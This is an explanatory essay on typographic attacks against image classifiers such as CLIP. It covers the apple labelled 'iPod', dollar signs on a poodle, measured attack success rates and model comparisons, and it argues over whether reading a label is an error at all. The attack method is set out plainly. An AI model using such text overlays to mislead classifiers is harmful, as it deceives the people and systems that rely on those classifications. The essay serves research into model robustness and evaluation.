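# Whether reading a label on an object is an error for image classifiers

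## How a classifier comes to call a labelled apple an iPod

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "apple" or "taxi". For most of the 2010s, researchers built classifiers by adjusting a neural network until its answers matched how people had sorted a collection of photographs by hand. ImageNet, the best-known of these collections, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the model of that name. CLIP did not need such sorting. It learned from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet, and it turned out to be able to read words that appeared in pictures.

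Two months after the announcement, researchers at OpenAI stuck a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. They used the term "typographic attack" for adding words to an object or image so that a model classifies it according to those words. Some later definitions assume that the model's answer is wrong. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test set of 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten notes, describes the added text as having "misleading semantics" and the resulting predictions as "incorrect". Yet people also read labels to find out what things are, and this is not considered a mistake. Deciding whether "iPod" is a mistake, and what kind, requires knowing what the model computes.

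### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP is a contrastive model, which means it learns to give matching images and captions similar numerical representations. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs.

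Each training step starts with a batch of N such pairs; for CLIP, N was 32,768. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program compares every image with every text. The measure is cosine similarity: scale both vectors to length one, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. This gives an N × N table in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training raises the diagonal entries relative to everything else in their row and column, by reducing the loss

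$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and text j, and α is a positive number, also learned, that sets how sharply the model separates high similarities from low ones. The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right text for image i out of all N texts, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for text i.

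This loss has no term for objects. Anything in the pixels that helps to pick out the right text lowers it, including the shape of a fruit, the style of a drawing, and lettering, since captions often repeat words visible in the picture. CLIP could therefore learn to read without anyone setting out to teach it. According to the author notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, first observed that the model was learning to read.

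OpenAI at first welcomed CLIP's ability to read. Its announcement described learning OCR (optical character recognition, or converting pictured text into characters) as "an example of an exciting behavior" that standard ImageNet models do not show. The ability was uneven. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, OpenAI reported 88% accuracy for CLIP against 99.75% for people. But when the company rendered film-review sentences as images, a simple classifier using CLIP's image vectors judged their sentiment as well as a basic text model that had the words themselves. So the vectors carry some of the meaning of written words as well as their appearance.

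### From captions to classes

Nothing so far is a classifier. To make one, the user writes a caption for each class, perhaps "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and lets the model pick the caption that best matches the picture. This is zero-shot classification: choosing among classes by comparing an image with a written caption for each, without training on those classes. The written descriptions on offer are the candidate captions. The procedure has four steps: encode the image, encode each caption, take the cosine similarities, then scale them and pass them through a function called softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. In symbols:

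$$s_k=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_k)\rVert},\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\alpha s_j}}$$

- x is the image, and t_k is the k-th of K candidate captions.
- f is the image encoder and g the text encoder, so f(x) and g(t_k) are vectors; the dot is the entry-by-entry product, summed, and the double bars give a vector's length.
- s_k is the cosine similarity between the image and caption k.
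- α is the scale learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100.
- p_k is the probability that the classifier assigns to caption k.

The probabilities p_k always add up to one, so the model has to divide all its probability among the captions supplied, whether or not any of them fits. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they show how much better the best caption fits than the other captions, but not how well it fits the picture. Given a photograph of a walrus and the captions "pizza" and "toaster", the classifier will divide its probability between the two, and may give one of them a very high probability.

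OpenAI's announcement gives a more troubling example of how the list of labels affects the result. The company had CLIP classify photographs of faces using a set of race labels plus a few terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under to the offensive terms. When OpenAI added the class "child", keeping the same pictures and network, the share fell to about 8.7%. A zero-shot classifier's percentages, including those for the apple, depend on both the picture and the list of labels.

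### The apple and the poodle

Goh and colleagues published their study of CLIP on 4 March 2021, and OpenAI posted about it the same day. The researchers found single units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to writing associated with it. Once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford proposed attacks that exploited this as a research direction, and Chelsea Voss, a co-author, found examples that worked on photographs of real objects.

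The famous example is a Granny Smith apple, photographed once bare and once with a note reading "iPod" attached. *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library AutoGluon, uses CLIP to score both photographs against six candidate captions ("Granny Smith", "iPod", "library", "pizza", "toaster" and "dough"). CLIP gives "Granny Smith" 99.9% for the bare apple. With the note attached, it gives "iPod" 97.6% and "Granny Smith" 2.4%.

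The captions' similarity scores differed by much less than their probabilities might suggest. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to α times the difference between their similarities. A ratio of 97.6 to 2.4 is about 40, whose natural logarithm is about 3.7, so with α at its cap of 100, the "iPod" caption beat the "Granny Smith" caption by roughly 0.037 on a scale from −1 to 1. Before the note was added, "Granny Smith" had led by about 0.067. The note therefore changed the difference in cosine similarity by about 0.1, which was enough to reverse the answer. "Granny Smith" was still hundreds of times likelier than any of the other four captions, which suggests that the network still detected the apple.

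In the second demonstration, CLIP classified a poodle as a piggy bank when its photograph was covered with dollar signs. One of the units that Goh and colleagues found responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Unlike the label on the apple, the dollar signs are only associated with the class and do not spell its name.

OpenAI discussed these results under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". It wrote that it could "fool the model into making absurd classifications" and that the attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper". In its caption for the apple photograph, it described the model as "erroneously" classifying the fruit as an iPod.

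Goh and colleagues measured how often the attack works on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They printed a word eight times over each picture, always in the same positions, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often the classifier's top answer switched to the class they were aiming at. "Trash" switched the answer to waste container in 95.4% of the pictures, "shark" to great white shark in 62.2%, and "meow" to Siamese cat in 46.5%. Dollar signs switched it to piggy bank in only 36.4%, so the poodle picture shows a success for an attack that fails more often than it works.

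Later that month Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variants and concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. If taken literally, the slogan misdescribes the mechanism. CLIP's image encoder makes one vector from the whole picture, and both fruit and lettering affect that vector, with no earlier stage in which reading decides the result. The paper's own examples fit better with the idea that object and lettering compete. A small "bike" written across a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its first choice, while "mountain bike" in larger letters did change it. These are single pictures, so they suggest that the size of the lettering matters but don't show how much.

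### What, if anything, went wrong

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, soon objected to the phrase "typographic adversarial attack" because it suggests that CLIP is "dumb and making an elementary mistake". He pointed out that the model had to complete a caption such as "an image of ???" with a single class from the ImageNet list. It might have represented the image fully, as an apple with a piece of paper on it that reads "iPod", but the format gave it no way to express this. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, went further in a reply, saying these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible". He gave CLIP credit for reading the text and pointed to trials in which captions that mention the note did much better.

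The same issue of the newsletter describes an experiment that strengthens the complaint. Stanislav Fort took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and pasted the true class name onto each test picture, so that a picture of a deer had the word "deer" on it. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The model was using the word "deer" just as it had used the word "iPod", but here its answers would be graded as correct.

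How far does Shah's defence reach? It fits zero-shot classification well, where the captions really are all the model has to choose from. It fits the success rates that Goh and colleagues measured less well, because they obtained those with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on top of a network's vectors, here with ImageNet's own object labels. It has no caption to complete, and its training examples had already settled which answers counted as right. "Trash" still won 95.4% of the time. (Then again, some of ImageNet's waste containers may well have "trash" written on them, in which case the probe had been rewarded for using the word.)

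Asking a question is another way to remove the excuse. A vision-language model, in the sense used here, takes an image and a question and answers in words. Typically an image encoder, often one borrowed from a contrastive model, passes its representation of the picture to a language model, which writes the reply. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) trace the change from contrastive matching to general-purpose visual assistants, and credit LLaVA, a model from 2023, with introducing the training that made open-ended question answering possible. CLIP can only rank the captions on its list, but a vision-language model can reply that the picture shows an apple with a note stuck to it. Because the question is part of the input, the answer can also depend on whether the user wanted to know about the fruit or the note. Westerhoff and colleagues use "VLM" for contrastive models and "LVLM" for models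 that answer questions, while Lu and colleagues use "VLM" for models that answer questions.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested both contrastive models and vision-language models. A contrastive model had to choose between two captions, one for the object and one for the word on the note. They asked each vision-language model "What entity is depicted in the image?" and gave it the same two options. For comparison, they covered the writing on each note with the note's own colour.

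| Model | Kind | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | contrastive | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | vision-language | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | vision-language | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | vision-language | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP scored 33.9%, where guessing would score 50%, so it followed the notes more often than not. The two LLaVA models use the same image encoder and both did better, especially the one with the larger language model. So a plain question plus a capable language model removes much of the effect, though not all of it, which is roughly what Shah's defence would predict. The test also told the vision-language models to reply with only the letter (a) or (b), so they couldn't mention both the object and the note. A model that does well on handwritten notes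 can still do badly on other misleading text. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 99.1% right on these photographs but only 54.8% on a set in which a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each picture, although its errors on that set may include questions it would have missed anyway.

The engineering literature has mostly sided with OpenAI. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), for example, treats the added words as "lexical interference" with visual perception. But the apple is hard to fit with this view, because CLIP read the letters correctly and connected them with the right product. It then ranked "iPod" above "Granny Smith" as a match for a picture that contains an apple and the word "iPod", and ranking captions by how well they match a picture is the one task it was trained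 for. The network never produced the sentence "this object is an iPod". People reading the percentages supply that sentence when they take each caption as a claim about what the object is. OpenAI took the captions that way and saw an error. Shah took them as attempts at a one-word caption for the whole picture, which makes "iPod" at least a defensible choice. The percentages can't settle whether the model made an error, because the two sides agree on them and disagree about what the classifier was asked to do.

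## Fixing the question before judging the answer

The question "what is this?" is ambiguous, and so is a caption that stands in for it, such as "a photo of an iPod". Someone who asks it may want to know what kind of thing an object is, what a container holds, what business a building houses, what some text says, or what caption would suit the whole photograph. When a picture contains writing, these questions often have different right answers.

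*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of questions about pictures, calls a question ambiguous when the people answering it are in effect answering different questions. It treats pictures that lack the information for an answer as a separate case. The picture of the apple with its note has enough information, since anyone can see the fruit and read the word, but it is unclear what to report. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) draws on 224,775 crowdsourced judgements of why people answered the same question about the same picture differently, and ambiguity accounted for 81.3% of the disagreements.

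### Five tasks behind "what is this?"

Take a glass bottle with a label reading "root beer", and the apple with its note.

| Task | Bottle labelled "root beer" | Apple with a note reading "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing is the object? | A bottle | An apple |
| What does the container hold? | Root beer, if the label is true | No answer: an apple is not a container |
| What business does the building house? | No answer: there is no building | No answer: there is no building |
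| What does the text say? | "Root beer" | "iPod" |
| Which caption would accompany the photograph? | Perhaps "a bottle of root beer" | Perhaps "an apple labelled iPod", or a joke about the company |

"What kind of thing is the bottle?" is an object question, meaning one about what a thing is, while "What does its label say?" is a reading question, meaning one about the text in an image. Questions about contents and businesses are harder to classify. They are about the thing rather than the words, but the words are often the best way to answer them, since root beer and cola look much alike through brown glass. Whether the words describe the object (label text) or merely appear on it (message text) affects how far to trust them, but not which question someone asked.

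The rows with no answer matter because a zero-shot classifier always chooses one of the captions it is given. If all the candidate captions name businesses, CLIP may well classify the apple as an electronics shop.

Published test sets differ in which of these tasks they set. ImageNet has classes for vessels, such as "water bottle". *Integrating Scene Text and Visual Appearance for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a collection of drink bottles in which the right answers are drinks, such as root beer, ginger ale and vodka, judging by the examples in *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020). The same photograph could go into either collection, but the right answer would be the vessel in the first and the drink in the second. Similarly, the classifier in *Ontological Supervision for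 Fine Grained Classification of Street View Storefronts* (Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2015) sorts shopfronts in street photographs into 208 kinds of business, so the answer "shopfront" would be true but useless for telling them apart.

After choosing a task, we still have to decide what determines the right answer. It could be the label annotators gave the picture, the model's training objective, or the purpose of the person using the model.

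### The label in the test set

Published accuracy figures measure agreement with a ground truth, the answer that a test counts as correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces how ImageNet got its ground truth. ImageNet's creators chose a class, put its name and synonyms into search engines, and showed the resulting pictures to crowd workers in grids. The workers selected every picture that contained an object of that class, with instructions to ignore clutter. They never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. So the label "Granny Smith" means that a search for Granny Smiths turned up the picture and that enough workers agreed there was one in it, whether or not the apple is the main object.

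Tsipras and colleagues then asked new annotators to identify every object in 10,000 of these pictures and pick the main one. Objects from more than one class appeared in 2,156 pictures, and in 650 of those most annotators picked a main object other than the one named by the dataset label. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Annotators often accepted several incompatible labels for a single object when they judged one label at a time, but far fewer when they had to choose among labels side by side.

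In the same year, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures on which researchers usually test classifiers, in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They kept the original label wherever six models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five raters each judged up to eight proposed labels at a time. This gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and left 3,163 with none. About 29% of the re-annotated pictures had several objects or fell under classes that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues proposed counting a classifier's top answer as correct if it matched any of a picture's labels. By that measure, ImageNet's original labels scored 90.02%, and two of the classifiers they tested scored about half a point higher.

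They also showed that a model can learn which of several valid labels a labelling procedure tends to produce. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time.

Later relabelling has found more pictures with several valid labels, though estimates of their share vary widely. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts it at about 16% for ImageNet, using Beyer's labels, and about 48% for ImageNetV2, a later set collected in nearly the same way. In the newest and most thorough effort, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through the ImageNet validation set and found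 several valid labels for 33.3% of the pictures, against 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, which includes the 3.8% of pictures that show no object from any ImageNet class.

Some of the spread comes from the instructions. Volkov's annotators at first marked every object they could find, including items a few dozen pixels across. The result depended on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. The number of right answers for a photograph therefore depends partly on what annotators are asked, and the apple raises the same problem.

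Annotators in the same study marked objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture. These include 284 pictures with a single valid label, for which ImageNet's ground truth requires the answer a reader would give. SigLIP2, a contrastive model, got 96.5% of these right, compared with 89.1% of all single-label pictures. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on labelled pictures without captions, did worse on them, getting 82.0% right compared with 88.8% of all single-label pictures. Even 82.0% is oddly high if reading is the only way to identify the objects. Either the pictures hold other clues, or the network has learned what certain words look like. So the test set that supplied the classes for the iPod apple also contains pictures on which a model that ignores text is at a disadvantage.

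The relabelling studies don't make "iPod" a correct label for the apple. They add labels for things that are in the picture, and no iPod is. Volkov and colleagues do accept toys and drawings as members of a class, with a special mark for things that visually mimic it, but a note reading "iPod" doesn't look like a music player. The studies do show that a model's disagreement with the ground truth is weak evidence of a mistake. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), an earlier review of models' remaining ImageNet errors, which focused on pictures with several labels, found that nearly half were valid alternatives.

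### The objective the model learned from

CLIP was trained on captions rather than ImageNet's labels, so one could argue that its answers should be judged against captions. Whether reading the text on an object is an error would then depend partly on how often captions repeat the words in a picture.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-reading program over nearly two billion captioned web pictures from the public collection LAION-2B. It found text in 54.6% of them. About 61% of the captions for those pictures shared at least one exact word with the text. Over the whole collection, 15.4% of the words in captions also appeared in the picture, or 30.5% counting near matches, to allow for the program's misreadings. Lin and colleagues call a caption that repeats such words a "parrot caption".

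These figures may not match CLIP's own training data, because OpenAI used a different collection. The makers of LAION-2B also used CLIP to choose its contents, discarding every pair whose picture and caption it scored below 0.28. Since matching text raises CLIP's score, this selection probably favoured parrot captions. Lin and colleagues also examined Conceptual 12M, whose makers used fixed rules instead of CLIP. In that collection, 37.1% of pictures contained text, and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the picture (16.8% with near matches). Captions there repeat text from the picture less often, but the practice is still common. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports text in about 40% of the 1.1 billion pictures used to train models at Apple.

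Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION pictures to see how much the words matter to CLIP. The average similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over same-shaped areas in random places lowered it only to 0.326, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the words and the rest from damage to the picture.

They then trained new models on different selections from LAION-2B. The ImageNet column below comes from contrastive models trained on 12 million pairs. The other columns come from BLIP, a model that can also answer questions, which was trained on 3 million pairs and then trained further for each task. VQAv2 contains questions about ordinary photographs, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading. The last column shows how often the model picked the right caption for pictures whose captions draw on text in the picture.

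| Training pictures | ImageNet, zero-shot | VQAv2 | TextVQA | Captions that draw on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 71.1% | 15.4% | 72.5% |
| Only pictures without text | 40.9% | 71.2% | 13.7% | 48.7% |
| Only pictures with text | 12.9% | 68.9% | 19.1% | 81.4% |

Removing pictures with text made the models better at recognising objects and worse at reading. A further experiment suggests that the captions harmed object recognition more than the pictures did. Lin and colleagues trained models on 3 million pictures that all contained text. The model scored 19.3% on ImageNet when no caption word appeared in the picture, close to the 20.4% from a random sample of that size, but only 1.2% when every caption word appeared. A model can meet the training objective on such pairs by matching the written words to the caption, so it learns almost nothing about what things look like.

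Cao and colleagues tried the filtering on a larger scale, training each model for the same number of steps. Dropping every picture with text raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.66% to 70.77%. On copies of the ImageNet pictures with the name of an easily confused class added, accuracy rose from 35.73% to 68.78%.

These results support counting "iPod" as a correct answer by the standard of the model's training. Captions often repeat the words in a picture, so a visible "iPod" is a good reason to expect a caption about iPods. Training rewarded the model for ranking such a caption first.

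The mathematics makes the standard more exact. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the contrastive loss is lowest when

$$\alpha\, s(x,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+c$$

- s(x, t) is the similarity between picture x and caption t, and α is the learned scale.
- p(t | x) is the probability that a picture like x comes with caption t.
- p(t) is how common that caption is over the whole collection.
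- c is a constant that does not depend on the picture or the caption.

By this standard, the best caption is the one whose probability the picture raises by the largest factor. The standard depends on how people caption photographs and doesn't refer to what an object is. Pictures containing the word "iPod" are presumably mostly advertisements, packaging and photographs of iPods, so the word should greatly raise the probability of an "iPod" caption. A green apple also raises the probability of a "Granny Smith" caption, but many people would just write "apple".

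Even on its own terms, the defence doesn't quite establish that "iPod" was right. It depends on how people caption photographs of apples with notes on them, and such photographs were surely rare in CLIP's training data. The natural caption mentions both the Granny Smith and the iPod label, as OpenAI's own caption for its photograph does. When each candidate caption names only one class, the training objective doesn't clearly favour either.

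A more serious objection is that a training objective doesn't determine what a user asked for. It explains why a model gives an answer, and it may show that the model learned what it was trained to do, but the person with the apple may not have wanted a caption. If an answer were correct whenever it matched captioners' habits, CLIP would be correct to match people's faces with words like "criminal" wherever captioners did the same. Nobody defends those answers that way. The objection also applies to classifiers that learn from labels. In the "desktop computer" result, naming the computer and not the monitor was right under the training objective, but it wouldn't help a user who wanted to know about the monitor.

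People who object to reading also assume a purpose, even if they don't state it. Lin and colleagues call CLIP's reading a "bias" and report that parrot captions harm what models learn. Their results support this for recognising objects but show the opposite for captions that draw on text. At the end of the paper, they concede that the word "EMILY" on a bag is a distraction but slogans and brand logos are part of what the picture is about. Cao and colleagues argue that reading is a different problem from visual understanding and belongs in a separate module. That is a reasonable way to build a system for object questions, but it can't show that a user who pointed a camera at a label didn't want it read.

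### The person asking

Blind people use these systems for a mix of purposes. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a diary study of blind users, reading questions such as "What is written on the door?" came up in 20.33% of the interactions participants recorded. Questions about identity came up in 8.79%. These included "What is it?", "What is in the boxes?" and a question about whether a Stonyfield product was yogurt. Someone who knows the brand but can't see the tub probably wants to know what is in it, not that it is a plastic tub.

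Some questions about an object can be answered only by reading its text. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), a participant photographed a nutrition label and asked whether the bread had fibre, and how much. The question is about the bread, but looking at the loaf would not answer it. Someone sorting the root beer bottle for recycling needs the answer "bottle", someone about to pour a drink from it needs "root beer", and someone checking its label for spelling mistakes needs the exact letters.

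The ground truth determines a model's score, the training objective helps explain its behaviour, and whether an answer is right for the person who asked depends on their purpose. A ground truth is useful to that person only if the annotators answered the same question. People often leave their purpose unstated, so a critic and a defender of the same answer can each assume the purpose that suits them. Writing down the task before judging the answer avoids this problem.

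### Writing the task down

A usable specification has four entries.

1. **The object referred to.** Say whether "this" means the fruit, the note or the whole scene. If the user's question leaves it open, say what the model should do. *AQuA* (2026), a set of ambiguous questions about pictures, offers a sensible rule taken from how people talk: infer the object when the context makes it obvious, list the candidates when there are several plausible ones, and ask when the doubt is too great. Its example of a question that calls for asking is "What shape is this furniture?" in a room full of sofas and tables.

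2. **The property wanted.** Name it, and say how specific the answer should be, since "fruit", "apple" and "Granny Smith" are all true. Test makers often skip this step. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) found 59% of the questions in one test set and 47% in another to be ambiguous. "How big can this plant become?", for instance, doesn't say whether to give the height or the width. A model that gives the other measurement loses the mark despite a true answer.

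3. **The permitted evidence.** Say whether the model may use text, and if so which text, and whether it may use the surroundings. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin. A festival crowd makes one look like body paint, and a beach makes the other look like sunscreen, though either could be either. If the rules exclude surroundings, neither picture has a definite answer.

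4. **The answer when text and appearance conflict.** The model might follow appearance, follow the text, report both, or decline to answer. This entry decides the case of the apple, and it is the easiest to forget, because on most labelled objects the text and the appearance agree.

Here are three tasks written out this way.

| Entry | Sorting fruit | Helping a blind person choose a drink | Transcribing notes |
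|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The fruit, without anything stuck to it | The bottle in the person's hand | The note |
| Property | Variety | Contents | Exact wording |
| Permitted evidence | Shape, colour and skin | Label, liquid and shape of the bottle | Lettering |
| If text and appearance conflict | Name the fruit | Report both and say that they disagree | Give the words |

"iPod" is the wrong answer for the fruit sorter and the only right answer for the transcriber, even if both are looking at the same photograph. Tests that ask about both the object and the text in one image rely on this difference. OpenAI's demonstration left at least the last two entries unspecified.

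The first draft of a specification will probably have gaps. Volkov and colleagues expected earlier studies of ImageNet's problems to let them finalize their guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly as annotators ran into questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. A trial on a small batch of pictures, including some where text and appearance disagree, should expose many of the gaps. The people writing the rules should finish them before seeing the model's answers to the real test, because afterwards they could too easily choose the version of the question that makes a given answer right or wrong.

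## Weighing the text as evidence of what the object is

When a model is asked what an object is and may use any text it can see, how much a word should count against the object's shape, colour and texture depends on how often objects of the kind the word suggests carry it, and how often other objects do.

### Labels and messages

In *Label or Message*, Takeshita, Shioyama and Uchida (2020) sort the text around us by what people use it for. Message text passes from one person to another, and its content doesn't depend on what carries it, so a paragraph means the same on paper as on a phone. Label text describes the object it is attached to, as the word "taxi" on a car does and the words on a poster don't. The word "taxi" adds information that the car's bodywork may not show.

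By this definition, the note on the apple is message text because it doesn't describe the apple, although it looks like a label in that it is attached to an object and names a kind of thing. We can tell only because we already know that the object is an apple. A classifier therefore can't first sort words into labels and messages and then rely on the labels, because the sorting requires identifying the object. It can still use how often particular words and objects occur together, which Takeshita and colleagues set out to count.

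### Words and objects in 1.7 million photographs

They used Open Images, a public collection in which boxes mark objects of 600 classes, and kept the 1,743,042 photographs that had such boxes. One program located about 7.4 million words in the pictures and another read them. A word counted as being on an object if its box lay entirely inside the object's box. Since boxes overlap, "army" on a jacket could count for the clothing, the man and the person. The team dropped very common words such as "the", corrected slight misreadings and discarded pairs that occurred fewer than three times, which left 19,543,919 word-object pairs. (The paper also gives an average of 64 appearances for each of its 30,182 words. That would fit a total ten times smaller, so the headline figure deserves some caution.)

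To find out which words point to particular objects, and which objects carry all sorts of words, they calculated two entropies:

$$H_k(J)=-\sum_{j\in J}P_{j\mid k}\log P_{j\mid k},\qquad H_j(K)=-\sum_{k\in K}P_{k\mid j}\log P_{k\mid j}$$

- k is a word from the vocabulary K, and j is a class of object from the set J.
- P_{j|k} is the share of word k's appearances that fall on objects of class j.
- P_{k|j} is the share of the words on class j that are word k.

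The entropy H_k(J) is zero for a word that appears on only one class of object and grows as the word's appearances spread more evenly over many classes. "Red", "go" and "look" had the highest values, so they are weak evidence of what an object is. The words in this table were among the ten with the lowest values.

| Word | Commonest object | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | building (577) | house (171) | poster (75) |
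| restaurant | building (376) | house (112) | billboard (51) |
| shift | computer keyboard (107) | laptop (56) | office supplies (30) |
| pale | bottle (141) | beer (113) | drink (25) |
| novel | poster (103) | book (79) | person (9) |

"Hotel" is a label in the ordinary sense. "Shift" labels one key, so it identifies a keyboard only indirectly, and "pale" presumably comes from "pale ale". "Novel" is mostly part of a message, but it is good evidence of a poster or a book because these have their own vocabulary. A rule of trusting labels and ignoring messages would therefore discard useful evidence.

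The other entropy, H_j(K), is high for objects that carry many different words. Posters and books had the highest values, followed by people, whose clothes carry slogans. Stop signs had the lowest. The word "stop" appeared on a stop sign in 312 cases, and the next most common word, "cancer", in 10.

iPods were also near the bottom of that list. The commonest word on them was "menu", with 153 cases, followed by "music" with 21 and "video" with 5. The word "iPod" can therefore have appeared on iPods five times at most in these counts. The name may be a natural caption for a picture of an iPod, but it is seldom what a camera finds written on one.

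Fruit rarely has words on it. Takeshita and colleagues ranked 520 classes by the average number of words on each object, and lemons, oranges and pomegranates were among the 40 lowest, along with geese, hedgehogs and human ears. Only about 50 classes averaged one word or more, and almost all of the 40 highest were manufactured objects. Reading therefore can't help much in identifying most fruit, and we can learn little from the survey about what a word on a lemon means when there is one.

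Entropy has a limitation as a guide to evidence. P_{j|k} depends on how common each object is in the collection, and Open Images may contain many more buildings than, say, hotel keys. To decide between two answers, it is better to ask how much more often the word appears on one kind of thing than on the other. Takeshita and colleagues did this for buses and trains:

$$\rho(k)=\log\frac{P(k\mid \text{bus})}{P(k\mid \text{train})}$$

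The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. "Emergency", "coach" and "university" were among the words that favoured buses most. Their example is a bus so hidden by other objects that it could pass for a train, until one notices the word "school" on its side. They found fewer discriminative words for boats and cars. The likelihood ratio is the right quantity to estimate, but their estimates are rough because they pooled words and classes with similar meanings to make up for small counts.

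### How much reading helps

Engineers have tested how much reading helps a classifier by giving it the words in a picture and measuring the improvement. The usual score is mean average precision. For each class, the classifier ranks all the test pictures by how well they seem to fit, and the score is high if the true members come first. Averaging these scores over the classes gives a figure between 0 and 100.

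In *Con-Text*, Karaoglu, Tao and colleagues (2017) used text and appearance to classify 24,255 ImageNet pictures of 28 kinds of building, such as bakeries, pharmacies and pawnshops. Text alone scored 28.4, appearance alone 60.3 and the two together 70.7. Text alone scored badly partly because many pictures had none. Only 21% of the bistros showed any, compared with 89% of the dry cleaners. Their second paper on the same pictures, *Words Matter*, shows a bakery and a pizzeria that are almost impossible to tell apart without their signs. A better reading method and stronger visual features raised the combined score to 77.3.

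Bai and colleagues used the same pictures and their own collection of drink images. Their model weights each word by how relevant it seems to the picture, so "root" counts for more than "natural" in a picture of root beer. *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* describes a 2020 model that also compares words with individual regions of the picture.

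| Work | Pictures | Without a text reader | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Con-Text* | buildings | 60.3 | 70.7 |
| *Words Matter* | buildings | 64.7 | 77.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | buildings | 61.3 | 79.6 |
| Bai and colleagues | drinks | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph* | buildings | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph* | drinks | 75.0 | 77.5 |

Giving the 2020 model the position of each word and object in the picture raised its scores further, to 85.8 for buildings and 79.9 for drinks. Position helps because a word above a shop door is more likely to be the shop's sign than a word elsewhere in the street.

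The gain from reading varied widely between classes. In Bai and colleagues' results, reading raised the score for discount houses from 3.1 to 51.7, for dry cleaners from 49.0 to 93.3 and for vodka from 75.9 to 85.7. It raised the score for Coca-Cola only from 94.1 to 95.8, and for massage parlours from 81.4 to 81.8. Reading helps most when appearance alone doesn't identify the object. The gain was 26.2 points on pictures of buildings with text and 5.9 points on those without. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain on pictures without text to a side effect of the way they trained the model.

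A classifier without a text reader still receives the lettering as part of the image and may learn what certain signs look like. According to *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph*, the shopfront classifier of Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues learned by itself to rely on signs, though it had no separate reader. Comparisons with such classifiers therefore probably understate how much classifiers rely on text.

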